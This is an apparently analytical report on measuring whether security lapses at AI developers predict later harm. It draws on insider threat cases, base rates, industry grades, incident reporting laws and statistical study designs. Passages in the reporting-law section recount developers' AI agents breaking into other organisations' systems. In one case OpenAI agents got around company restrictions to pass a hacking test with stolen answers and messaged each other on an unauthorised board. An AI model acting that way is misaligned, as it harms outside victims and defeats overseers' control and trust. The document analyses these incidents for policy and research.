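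Of the three cases, this is the only one with a written warning before the harm came to light. Supervisors recorded the September incident in a memo about seven months before the arrest, but by then Teixeira had been leaking for more than half a year. The memo was therefore a sign of harm already in progress, much like the auditors' reports that came after a fraud had started. The inspector general concluded that a proper report to security officials would probably have shortened the leaks by several months. That would have been a large benefit, but it would not have prevented the leaks. Controls on printing might have stopped the later leaks, when he photographed documents, but not the earlier ones, when he typed out the text.

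The memos also look more damning now than they would have in 2022. Curiosity about intelligence is probably common among people who work in an intelligence unit, and nobody has published how many other airmen received similar warnings and did not leak anything.

Bunn and Sagan had described much the same failure nine years earlier. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a great deal of paperwork, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to move to another base. Two counter-terrorism offices had seen his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring the emails. In both cases, speaking up would have brought immediate trouble that people could avoid by staying silent.

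### Why such cases can't give a relative risk

Researchers have collected many more insider cases than these. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has one of the best-known collections. Its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) describes how the programme built on a joint study with the US Secret Service. In a Carnegie Mellon study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97% of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion.

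The 97% is the share of saboteurs who had worried someone. To use such worries as a warning sign, an employer needs to know what share of employees who worry someone become saboteurs, and what the share is among everyone else. The study included only saboteurs, so it can't be used to estimate either figure.

Suppose there are 100 saboteurs among about a million employees, and 97 of them had worried a colleague. The relative risk then depends on how many harmless employees had done the same:

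| Harmless employees who had worried a colleague | Saboteurs among all who had worried a colleague | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | About 290 |
| 50% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 32 |
| 97% | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

All three rows fit the study equally well. The 97% may be too high, since an attack prompts colleagues to recall things they would otherwise have forgotten. The evidence on lapses has the same gap. If every Russian plant had accounts as loose as Luch's, the accounts couldn't explain why the theft happened there. Testing whether loose accounts predict theft would require a comparison group of plants without thefts.

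Bunn and Sagan report that in January 2004 a government inspector found that guards at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, had been cheating in mock attacks for years. Their managers had told them in advance which buildings the "attackers" would target, and the guards' employer had earned $2.2 million in bonuses for their scores. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences to a building full of weapons-grade uranium while the guards ignored the alarms. An official had recorded weak security long before this break-in. But, as with the staff warnings at OpenAI, we would also need to know how many equally bad reports were not followed by an incident. Adding more cases that ended in one wouldn't tell us that.

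The number of people who did no harm is known for one group, US security clearance holders. Lang (2022), in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, reports that the US has convicted just over 200 spies since the Second World War, while more than 20 million people have held clearances. That is about one in 100,000, which Lang considers too rare for a valid predictive model. A test with the breach forecasts' 90% true-positive rate and 10% false-positive rate would flag about 180 spies and two million innocent people.

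This helps explain why the evidence on managing staff risk is so thin. Martin and Mercer found limited evidence for many of the usual practices, and they call the field immature and somewhat neglected compared with cybersecurity. In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams say that the shortage of public cases involving nuclear plants makes it hard to identify causes or propose effective protection.

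### What the cases can give

Individual cases are good evidence of how thefts can happen. One well-investigated theft is enough to show that a loss allowance can hide stolen uranium, and a plant manager can then check for the same weakness without knowing how often it leads to theft. Most of Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons are similarly useful without such frequencies. They are warnings to managers not to assume that their staff are loyal, that background checks will catch everyone or that people follow the rules.

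A collection of cases can also show the most that a control could have prevented. According to Lang, all but one of the convicted spies seem to have had no plans to spy when they joined the government, so vetting them for such plans at the start could have caught at most one. In a related study of people who took secrets out of government workplaces, 73% used no technology. They mostly hid papers in bags or clothing, and eleven people memorised what they wanted. Software that watches for suspicious file transfers could therefore have caught at most 27%. These figures don't need a comparison group, because they describe only people who did harm. They may not apply to AI developers, though, because a thief can't memorise model weights.

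Warning signs are useful too, if an employer treats them as a reason to ask questions. Lang says that in most incidents somebody at the organisation had noticed something, but either kept quiet or told people who mishandled the report. He recommends following up quickly and without punishment, since someone who tries to open unfamiliar files may be a thief or a keen employee.

Finally, some cases show how long harm can go unnoticed. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists 18 incidents involving uranium or plutonium from the former Soviet Union. For 13 of them, the date of the theft is unknown. The other five are below.

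| Source of the uranium | Taken | Recovered | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreyeva Guba naval base | July 1993 | The same day | Security forces caught the thieves |
| Luch institute | May–September 1992 | October 1992 | Police were investigating something else |
| Sevmorput shipyard | November 1993 | June 1994 | A suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer |
| Elektrostal fuel plant | May 1994 | June 1995 | Agents posed as buyers |
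| Obninsk institute | Early 1992 | May 1993 | It turned up in a Lithuanian bank vault |

At most two of the 18 thefts were discovered because someone noticed that material was missing. Far more often, the theft was discovered when the thief tried to sell the material, and in most of the early cases the "buyers" were undercover agents. Potter and Sokova therefore suspect that the known cases are unrepresentative. A competent thief who already had a buyer wouldn't appear in the table.

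Even the number of thefts is uncertain. Russian officials have at various times put the number of thefts of weapons-usable material anywhere from zero to more than four dozen, and some Russian analysts suspect that the government invented or altered one of the 18 incidents. Between mid-1995 and 1998 there were almost no confirmed cases. Some analysts credited better security, paid for partly with foreign aid, while others thought the smugglers had become harder to catch, and the list of known thefts was consistent with both explanations.

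## Measuring lapses and later harm

To test whether lapses predict harm at AI developers, a researcher needs a dated record of each developer's security and a separate record of later harm. Neither exists in a usable form. Five kinds of source give partial information about lapses, and they differ most in whether they show what a developer does or what it says it will do.

| Source | What it shows | Who controls what becomes public | Practice or promise? |
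| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External scans | Faults and leaked keys visible on the internet | The scanning firm | Practice |
| Safety frameworks and their grades | The developer's stated plans | The developer | Promise |
| Staff reports | What individual employees saw | The employee, within limits set by contracts and the law | Practice |
| Independent audits | Internal records, systems and interviews | Mostly the developer | Practice, if auditors get enough access |
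| Assessed security levels | An expert's view of which attackers the developer could withstand | The developer, or whoever leaks the grade | A mixture |

### Leaked keys

The security firm Wiz scanned the 50 private companies on a Forbes list of leading AI firms for leaked passwords and access keys, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the remaining companies had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) covered the study that November.

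Wiz searched more widely than most scanners do, covering old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal pages. It identified employees partly by looking for accounts that followed the company or named it in their profiles. One token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 of a company's private models. If those included the company's best models, this was a serious security lapse, though Wiz doesn't report that anyone else used the token.

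Wiz has a commercial interest in alarming results. Sukonik and Ghalleb (2025), in *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed*, advertise a Wiz product that finds leaked secrets, and Wiz's report on AI companies ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Wiz also began with the hypothesis that any AI company with a large enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". This doesn't make the 65% wrong, since whether a key works is a matter of fact. But Wiz names only a few of the companies, so outsiders can't check the figure.

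The figure would also be hard to use for prediction. The list includes Anthropic, but also Glean, which makes office search software, and it leaves out Google and Meta because they aren't private companies. A yes-or-no test that two-thirds of companies fail also can't distinguish much between them. It would be better to measure how many keys each company leaked per employee and how many days it took to cancel them. Response times may vary considerably, since almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, while others led to prompt repairs. In the breach forecasts by Liu and colleagues, how long problems lasted was more informative than how many machines they affected.

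Like Bitsight's ratings, the scan has the advantage of predating the incidents of 2026. Wiz did not name the company with the 1,000 exposed models because it didn't have permission. If Wiz gave a researcher the companies' names in confidence, the researcher could check whether those that leaked keys in 2025 had more incidents the next year.

### Grades for published promises

A safety framework is a document describing how a developer plans to manage severe risks from its models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

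Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of these documents against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. One group of criteria covers the security measures that protect a model from theft, and here the scores are much more spread out:

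| Developer | Score for security measures |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |
| Naver | 0% |

Amazon came first because its framework describes its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. xAI, which says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", got no credit. We can't tell from either document which company's security is stronger.

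Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded the documents at face value, so a developer with a vague framework scores badly even if its security is strong, and detailed promises earn a good score even when the developer ignores them. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which committed to sharing test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall.

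A vague framework may even be a sign of good legal advice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but they can also lower their risk of a penalty by promising less.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover frameworks as well as topics such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. None of the six graded areas is devoted to security, although one indicator covers rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

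The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before any of the year's disclosures that developers' models had broken into other organisations' systems. Four developers went on to make such disclosures, and they are the four with the best grades. If the grades had nothing to do with it, this would happen only once in 126 times. Nobody should conclude that good safety practices lead to break-ins. The four probably have the most capable models, test them the most, and look harder for trouble. The index also rewards openness: one of its six areas is information sharing, and the five companies that answered its survey got the five highest grades. So a high grade may partly predict that a developer will tell us about an incident. (Later editions will be even harder to use, because a new indicator takes past safety incidents into account. A grade that already includes a developer's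 incidents can't fairly be used to predict them.)

### Staff, auditors and security levels

Employees see what a developer actually does, but the developer can discourage them from talking about it. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. A lack of public complaints may therefore mean that a developer has few problems or that its staff are afraid to speak.

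SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have good reason to believe they are reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. An engineer in another role who complained that everyone could read research notes on Slack would probably have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

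SB 53's rule on internal complaints may be its most useful part for researchers. Developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must let those same employees report dangers anonymously, update them every month, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Each large developer should therefore build up a dated file of warnings. Files from developers where nothing later goes wrong would provide the comparison missing from the accounts of OpenAI's ignored warnings, but the files are private. From January 2027, the state's attorney general will publish only anonymised, combined information about the reports that employees send to the state.

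Auditors could collect the same information from every developer in the same way. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its information security and internal use of AI, and propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best of current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

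A study would have to record the level of each audit along with its findings. Suppose two developers each have ten serious lapses, and a level 1 audit finds three of them while a level 2 audit finds seven. The developer that agreed to the more thorough audit would appear more than twice as badly run. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks according to Brundage and colleagues, so an undated finding is of little use. There is no sign yet of a US law that would produce such data. New York's lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits from their AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

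RAND's security levels would be the most convenient measure because they rate a developer's security with a single number. But outsiders know OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels only from press reports. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework refers to the same levels, but it uses them to recommend how well the company should protect a model, not to report how well it does. A single number also hides improvement, since a developer might add nine of the ten measures it needs to reach SL3 and still be at SL2. An assessor should also publish the number of missing measures, or at least give it to researchers.

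### Numbers a developer could report

Most of these problems would shrink if developers reported the following four figures on a fixed date each year and let an auditor check them. No leading developer seems to publish any of them.

| Measure | How to count it | An easy mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to read the weights | Everyone who could copy them on that date, including cloud staff and administrators who could give themselves access | Counting a shared account as one person |
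| Share of reads logged | Test reads that appear in the log ÷ all test reads | Testing only the main store |
| Days to remove a leaver's access | From the last working day until the last account closes | Leaving out accounts that are still open |
| Days to fix an audit finding | From the auditor's report until the auditor confirms the repair | Letting the developer decide when it has finished |

For the first measure, the number of people who can copy the weights matters more than their share of the workforce. If 60 people have that access, any of them could steal the weights or be bribed to hand them over, whether the company employs 300 people or 6,000.

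A developer can't use a log alone to work out what share of reads it records, because the missing reads aren't in it. Someone has to read files on purpose and check whether each read appears in the log. Suppose a tester makes five reads in each of four places: the main store, a backup, a research cluster and a cloud company's copy. If the backup keeps no log and the other three record every read, 15 of the 20 reads appear and the share is 75%. If the tester made all 20 reads in the main store, they would report 100% and miss the problem with the backup.

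Measuring how quickly leavers lose access requires similar care. Suppose ten people leave, nine lose their access the same day, and the tenth still has it 200 days later. The average delay for the closed accounts and the median for all ten are both zero days, even though a thief could still use the tenth account. The developer should therefore also report how many accounts stayed open for more than a week.

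The time taken to fix an audit finding is probably the best of the four for comparing developers, since it applies to any kind of lapse and slow repair was the most consistent warning sign at ordinary companies. It depends on how serious the findings are, so an auditor should grade them first and compare like with like. (A developer could otherwise improve its average by fixing 50 trivial faults in a day.)

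None of these numbers would have been much help in assessing the risk of the attack on Hugging Face, where the problem was a test environment that could reach the internet. As a fifth measure, the developer could report the share of its supposedly isolated environments from which a program can contact an outside address. To test this, it would put a harmless program in each environment and have it try every available route. Each measure covers a different lapse, so a study should use several.

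### Harms to count separately

A study that added up every harm linked to a developer would mix events with different causes. At least five outcomes need separate counts.

| Outcome | Lapse most likely to matter | What the public knows of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of model weights | Weak custody | No confirmed case at a leading developer |
| Other theft by staff | Broad access, weak monitoring | One conviction and several allegations |
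| Misuse through stolen access | Exposed keys, flaws at suppliers | A few cases, such as Storm-2139 |
| Harm by the developer's own agents | Poorly isolated tests | Disclosures by four developers in 2026 |
| Ordinary customer misuse | Weak customer checks and filters | Many cases, often reported by the developers |

Ordinary customer misuse may have little to do with internal security. A fraudster can open an account with his own bank card and ask for scam letters without needing a leaked key or a careless engineer. Better filters might prevent this, but limiting who can read the weights would not.

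Customer misuse is also so common that counting it with other harms would hide differences in the rarer ones. Suppose a developer with poorly isolated tests has four break-ins by its agents and 300 cases of customer misuse, while a similar developer with well-isolated tests has one break-in and 300 cases of misuse. The relative risk is 4 for break-ins but about 1.01 (304 ÷ 301) for all harms together, which makes the effect of isolation almost undetectable.

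Detection bias also affects measures of misuse. The Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI for regularly reporting malicious uses it has disrupted, and a developer without such reports would have fewer known cases. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

Some cases are hard to place in the five categories, so the researcher should set a rule for them in advance. One option is to classify each case by how the person or agent got access. The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work exploited a flaw, so their case would count as stolen access, even though they were also insiders in some sense. The recorder at OpenAI would count as theft by staff if a court finds that the engineer planted it to take information, and would be left out of the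 count until then.

### Public incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other public reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both are free and don't depend on a developer's permission.

The databases' coverage follows the news, however. A chatbot error that embarrasses an airline gets an entry quickly, while an employee's secret copying of files gets one only if it leads to a lawsuit or prosecution. The databases also don't record how many models, customers or test runs each developer had, so researchers can't calculate rates from them. Entries seldom show which security control failed, or whether anyone knew about the fault beforehand, because the original news reports often omit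 these details.

Dating errors are easier to fix. A researcher who dated the Medicare break-in of 19 June 2026 by its first news report would place it at least 83 days too late. If an auditor had found a lapse at OpenAI on 1 August, the lapse would wrongly appear to have come before the break-in.

The databases are therefore best used as a starting list. A researcher could take every entry that names a developer in the study, trace it to court papers or the developer's own account, and record four dates: when the harm began, when someone noticed it, when the victim learned of it, and when the public did. This would take perhaps a day per incident, which is feasible with a few dozen relevant cases across the whole industry. It would still miss incidents that never became public, and finding those would require mandatory reporting.

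### What the law makes reportable

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

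- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people" or causing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident
- loss of control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

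So if someone steals a leading model's weights, the developer doesn't have to tell California until somebody gets hurt. Even then, the developer would have to trace the injury to the stolen copy. The outcome for which public records are weakest is one that this law will rarely bring to light. (For its whistleblower rules, SB 53 uses a wider definition that includes thefts of weights that damage property, but this doesn't extend what developers must report.)

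The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to report unauthorised access to the weights, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that the event had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but did not have to injure anyone. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the state amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act now defines a critical safety incident the same way California's does.

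New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. But the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that investigates for two months before reaching that conclusion could still report on time.

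Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the removal of its weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The limit for a death is ten days. Because the breach is reportable in itself, a European regulator could learn of a theft that California's would not.

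| Rules | Is a theft of weights reportable if nobody is hurt? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | 72 hours from the developer's determination |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it is a serious breach | 5 days from awareness |

Researchers may not see much of this information, because California exempts the incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027 the state's emergency services office (Cal OES) must publish a yearly summary, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents, so researchers couldn't match them with a particular developer's lapses. No summary seems to have appeared early. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page about the law, links to a portal for submitting confidential reports and doesn't list any reports received.

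The reports will be short. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. IRMI reproduces the same four items from New York's act. Neither list includes the date the developer discovered the incident or the control that failed, so a regulator who wanted to study whether lapses lead to harm would have to ask for both.

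### What the Hugging Face attack shows about these laws

The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most serious known incident of its kind, and OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under any of the American laws. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine California's four categories of reportable incident, which they say New York and Illinois share. Three require actual harm to people or enormous damage, and the attack caused neither. The fourth applies only if several conditions are met at once.

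OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers. They may have deceived the company, or they may simply have used every means available, which isn't clearly deception. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet is a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of the mass casualties the law is meant to address.

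They wrote in July, before OpenAI and outside investigators published their full accounts. The later discovery that the agents had been exchanging messages for weeks on an unauthorised board somewhat strengthens the case for deception. It also suggests that a developer, which must decide whether an incident meets the definition before reporting it, may get the facts it needs only from the kind of investigation that a report would prompt.

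The EU category arguably fits the attack better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less certain how far the EU rules apply when one of the models involved is unreleased.

The break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models caused no known injuries either. California's first summary could therefore report zero critical safety incidents for a year in which four developers disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. That zero would be a misleading measure of harm and would not show that lapses in 2026 had no consequences.

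Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers should have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if no harm follows, with a simple notice at first and a fuller account once they have contained the problem. Their questions for OpenAI include how it detected the breach, how long that took, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether the test environment was secure enough. A study of lapses and later harm would need every developer to answer the same questions.

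However, wider reporting duties can make the data less complete. If a developer has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena would set a minimum standard for the assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company is worse off for assessing its risks carefully. The minimum standard would also help researchers. Anonymous reports would make developers more willing to be honest, but researchers could no longer tell whether the developers that had lapses were also the ones linked to later harm.

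## Study designs for a small number of developers

With about ten leading developers and one or two serious incidents a year, a test of whether lapses predict harm would probably miss even a doubled risk, even if an auditor graded every developer on the same day each year and someone else kept a fair list of later harms. Other designs extract more information from a few incidents, but each has its own weakness.

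### The basic model

The number of incidents to expect is a simple product:

expected incidents = developer-years × rate

A developer-year is one developer observed for one year. Microsoft's cloud engineers use a similar unit, the machine-year, when they count failures of rented virtual machines. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* that 100 machines running for one year count the same as one machine running for 100 years.

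The rate depends on more than lapses, so the full model has more terms:

E = T × r × L × S × C × V × Y

E is the expected number of incidents, T is the number of developer-years, and r is the yearly rate at a typical developer without the lapse. The other letters are multipliers for lapses (L), the developer's size (S), its models' capability (C), its value as a target (V) and the calendar year (Y). The researcher wants to estimate L, the relative risk.

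Suppose the baseline rate r is 0.1 incidents per year and we follow a developer for two years. Suppose also that its lapse doubles the rate, its size raises the rate by half, its leading model doubles the rate again, and the other two multipliers are 1. We would expect 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.2 incidents. In practice, researchers estimate all the multipliers together using Poisson regression.

Luck also affects how many incidents a developer has. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly *n* incidents is e^(−E) × Eⁿ ÷ n!, where E is the expected number. A developer with weak security that averages 0.2 incidents a year has a 37% chance of having none in five years, and one with strong security that averages 0.1 a year has a 61% chance. A clean five-year record is therefore poor evidence of good security.

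The model assumes that a lapse multiplies the risk by the same amount at every developer. That is doubtful, since a badly isolated test may be harmless with an older model and dangerous with a newer one. A careful researcher would estimate L separately for different generations of models, which takes even more incidents. (The model also counts true incidents, so each developer's total needs correcting for those that nobody saw.)

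### Which way each confounder pushes

Developer size could bias the result in either direction. Large developers tend to have more incidents. If they can also afford better security, as Gladstone AI's founder suggested, the group with strong security will contain most of the large companies, and the study will underestimate the harm from lapses. It will overestimate that harm if rapid growth leaves security gaps, because the growing companies will then be in the group with weak security.

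Differences in model capability probably hide part of the link between lapses and misuse. The developers with the best models run the riskiest tests, and they also seem to take security more seriously than most. Suppose a lapse doubles the risk of misuse and a leading model triples it. If 80% of developers without lapses and 20% of those with lapses have a leading model, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 for the group without lapses and 2 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.8 for the group with them. The measured relative risk is then 2.8 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.1, instead of 2.

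A developer's value as a target has the same effect, because companies that attract more attacks buy more protection. Gandal and colleagues allowed for this with measures such as revenue, staff numbers and use of cloud services. These wouldn't be enough for AI developers, since a small company with an unusually good model might attract more spies than a large one with an ordinary model. A researcher could also measure how far each developer's best model is ahead of the models that anyone can download.

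Because recorded AI incidents are rising, comparing a developer before and after it improves its security can make the improvement look harmful. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. If a developer fixed its lapses in 2024 and its incidents followed this trend, it would have 2.4 times as many in 2025 as in 2023, even if the fixes did no harm. Studies therefore have to compare developers within the same year.

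Whether incidents appear to be rising or falling can depend on whether they are counted per developer or per use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, so incidents may be falling per use while rising per developer. The paper warns that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, and that its incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted attempts.

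The formula has no variable for hasty management because nobody can measure it well. A company that rushes may both leave security gaps and train its models carelessly, which makes lapses look more harmful than they are. Adjusting for the other confounders wouldn't remove this bias.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. If loose access rules cause harm by letting more people read the weights, a study that compared only developers with the same number of readers would remove the effect it was meant to measure.

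### How many incidents a study needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting a link that exists. Suppose we follow ten otherwise identical developers for five years. Five have weak security and average 0.2 incidents a year each, and five have strong security and average 0.1.

The weak and strong groups each provide 25 developer-years. We expect 25 × 0.2 = 5 incidents in the weak group and 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 in the strong group, or 7.5 in total, which we round to eight.

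Pandey and colleagues describe the most powerful test for comparing two rates like these. It treats the total number of incidents as fixed and uses only how they divide between the groups. Each incident is equally likely to fall in either group if security makes no difference, but has a two-thirds chance of falling in the weak-security group if weak security doubles the risk.

We want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. Eight coin tosses give six or more heads 14.5% of the time, which is too often, and seven or more heads 3.5% of the time. So we can claim a link only if at least seven of the eight incidents are at weak developers. With a two-thirds chance for each incident, the probability of this is

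8 × (2/3)⁷ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁸ = 0.195

or about 20%. Even though the risk really is doubled, the study would miss it four times out of five.

To get an 80% chance of detection, we can use a standard approximation for the number of incidents:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 54

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. The ten developers have 1.5 incidents a year between them, so collecting 54 would take about 36 years. Two formulas in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* give 56 and 58 incidents under the same assumptions, so 54 is roughly right but slightly low.

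Marsh McLennan's insurance data contained roughly 375 years in which a company had an incident. The table shows the smallest relative risk a study could reliably detect with different totals, assuming two groups of equal size.

| Total incidents | Relative risk detectable with 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | About 9 |
| 54 | About 2 |
| 375 | About 1.3 |

With eight incidents, a study would reliably detect only an enormous effect, so a regulator could learn very little from a finding of "no significant difference".

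The real false-alarm rate is probably higher, because incidents tend to cluster. Suppose the eight incidents were four pairs, with each pair caused by a single mistake. If security made no difference, all four pairs would fall in the weak group one time in 16, so the false-alarm rate would be 6.25% instead of 3.5%. Pandey and colleagues say that real data almost never fit the test's assumptions exactly. They found cases where the test still worked well, but its actual false-alarm rate can differ from the one the researcher chose.

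Adding developers to a study has limited benefit. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) links 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 AI companies, but the database covers AI failures of every kind, and only those that a security lapse could have caused would count. Smaller companies may also be less attractive to spies, so each would add fewer incidents than a leading developer.

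### Smaller units

A researcher could compare teams, systems or access keys instead of whole developers. One developer might have 500 teams and many thousands of keys, and incidents involving them might be much more common than thefts of model weights. *A Case-Control Study to Measure Behavioral Risks of Malware Encounters in Organizations* similarly uses data from the security company Trend Micro to compare individual users and see which habits are associated with encountering malicious software.

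Teams at the same company share managers, software and attackers, so their results aren't independent. If the correlation between teams is 0.05, then by the formula for developers with a shared supplier, 500 teams are equivalent to 500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 19, independent teams.

Attackers can also move from one unit to another. Suppose a company protects half of its keys and a thief simply steals one of the others. The comparison would make the protection look perfect, although the company still lost a key. This may be part of the reason why multi-factor login did so well for individual accounts and so badly for whole organisations in the studies covered by *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*

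Comparing teams within one developer works best for deciding which control to use. It can't show whether badly run developers suffer more harm, because that requires comparing developers.

### The same developer at different times

Comparing a developer with itself removes every confounder that doesn't change over time, including ones nobody has measured. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) review such designs in *Core Concepts*, a guide for researchers who study the side effects of medicines. In one example, researchers compared each patient's use of a certain antibiotic in the 14 days before a heart attack with the same patient's use in 100 other 14-day periods.

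The equivalent for an AI developer would be a temporary lapse, such as a logging failure or a security exemption granted for a launch. Suppose developers have an exemption open in 10% of all fortnights. If exemptions make no difference, about 10% of incidents should follow a fortnight with an open exemption. If four of eight incidents followed one, the chance of seeing four or more by coincidence would be about one in 200.

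That example assumes a very strong effect. If an exemption only doubled the risk, a study with eight incidents would have about a 16% chance of detecting the effect, slightly lower than in the comparison between developers. The design removes confounders, but eight incidents are still too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

The design also needs exact dates, and Bots and colleagues say it suits brief exposures and sudden events. A theft of weights that nobody noticed for a year would be hard to use. Because the design includes only cases in which harm occurred, it can estimate relative risk but not how common the harm is.

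Permanent changes are harder to study. A developer often tightens its controls because of an incident, so the period before the change contains one. This makes lapses look dangerous even if the incident was bad luck. The medical guide *Medication safety research by observational study design* warns that estimates become biased when an event changes later exposure in this way. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a similar problem with a service for older people. Patients spent less time in hospital after joining, but some may have joined during a health crisis and would have recovered anyway.

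When there are few developers to study, a longer series of measurements helps. In an interrupted time series, the researcher estimates the trend before a change, extends it, and compares it with what happened afterwards. This requires many time points. In one set of simulations in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, the chance of detecting a change was 13% with 24 time points, 50% with 48 and 90% with 64. With monthly data, 64 points is more than five years. If a developer had no incidents in most months, the series would probably need to be longer.

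A developer that already plans to introduce a control could do so in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge design. With 20 test environments, for example, it might isolate five a month. Those still waiting would be the comparison group, and every environment would eventually get the control. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) recommends this design, having reported a before-and-after study that could not rule out the effects of other changes at the same organisations. The drawback is that some environments stay exposed for months. OpenAI's staged rollout of its package settings was close to a stepped-wedge design.

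### Matching victims with non-victims

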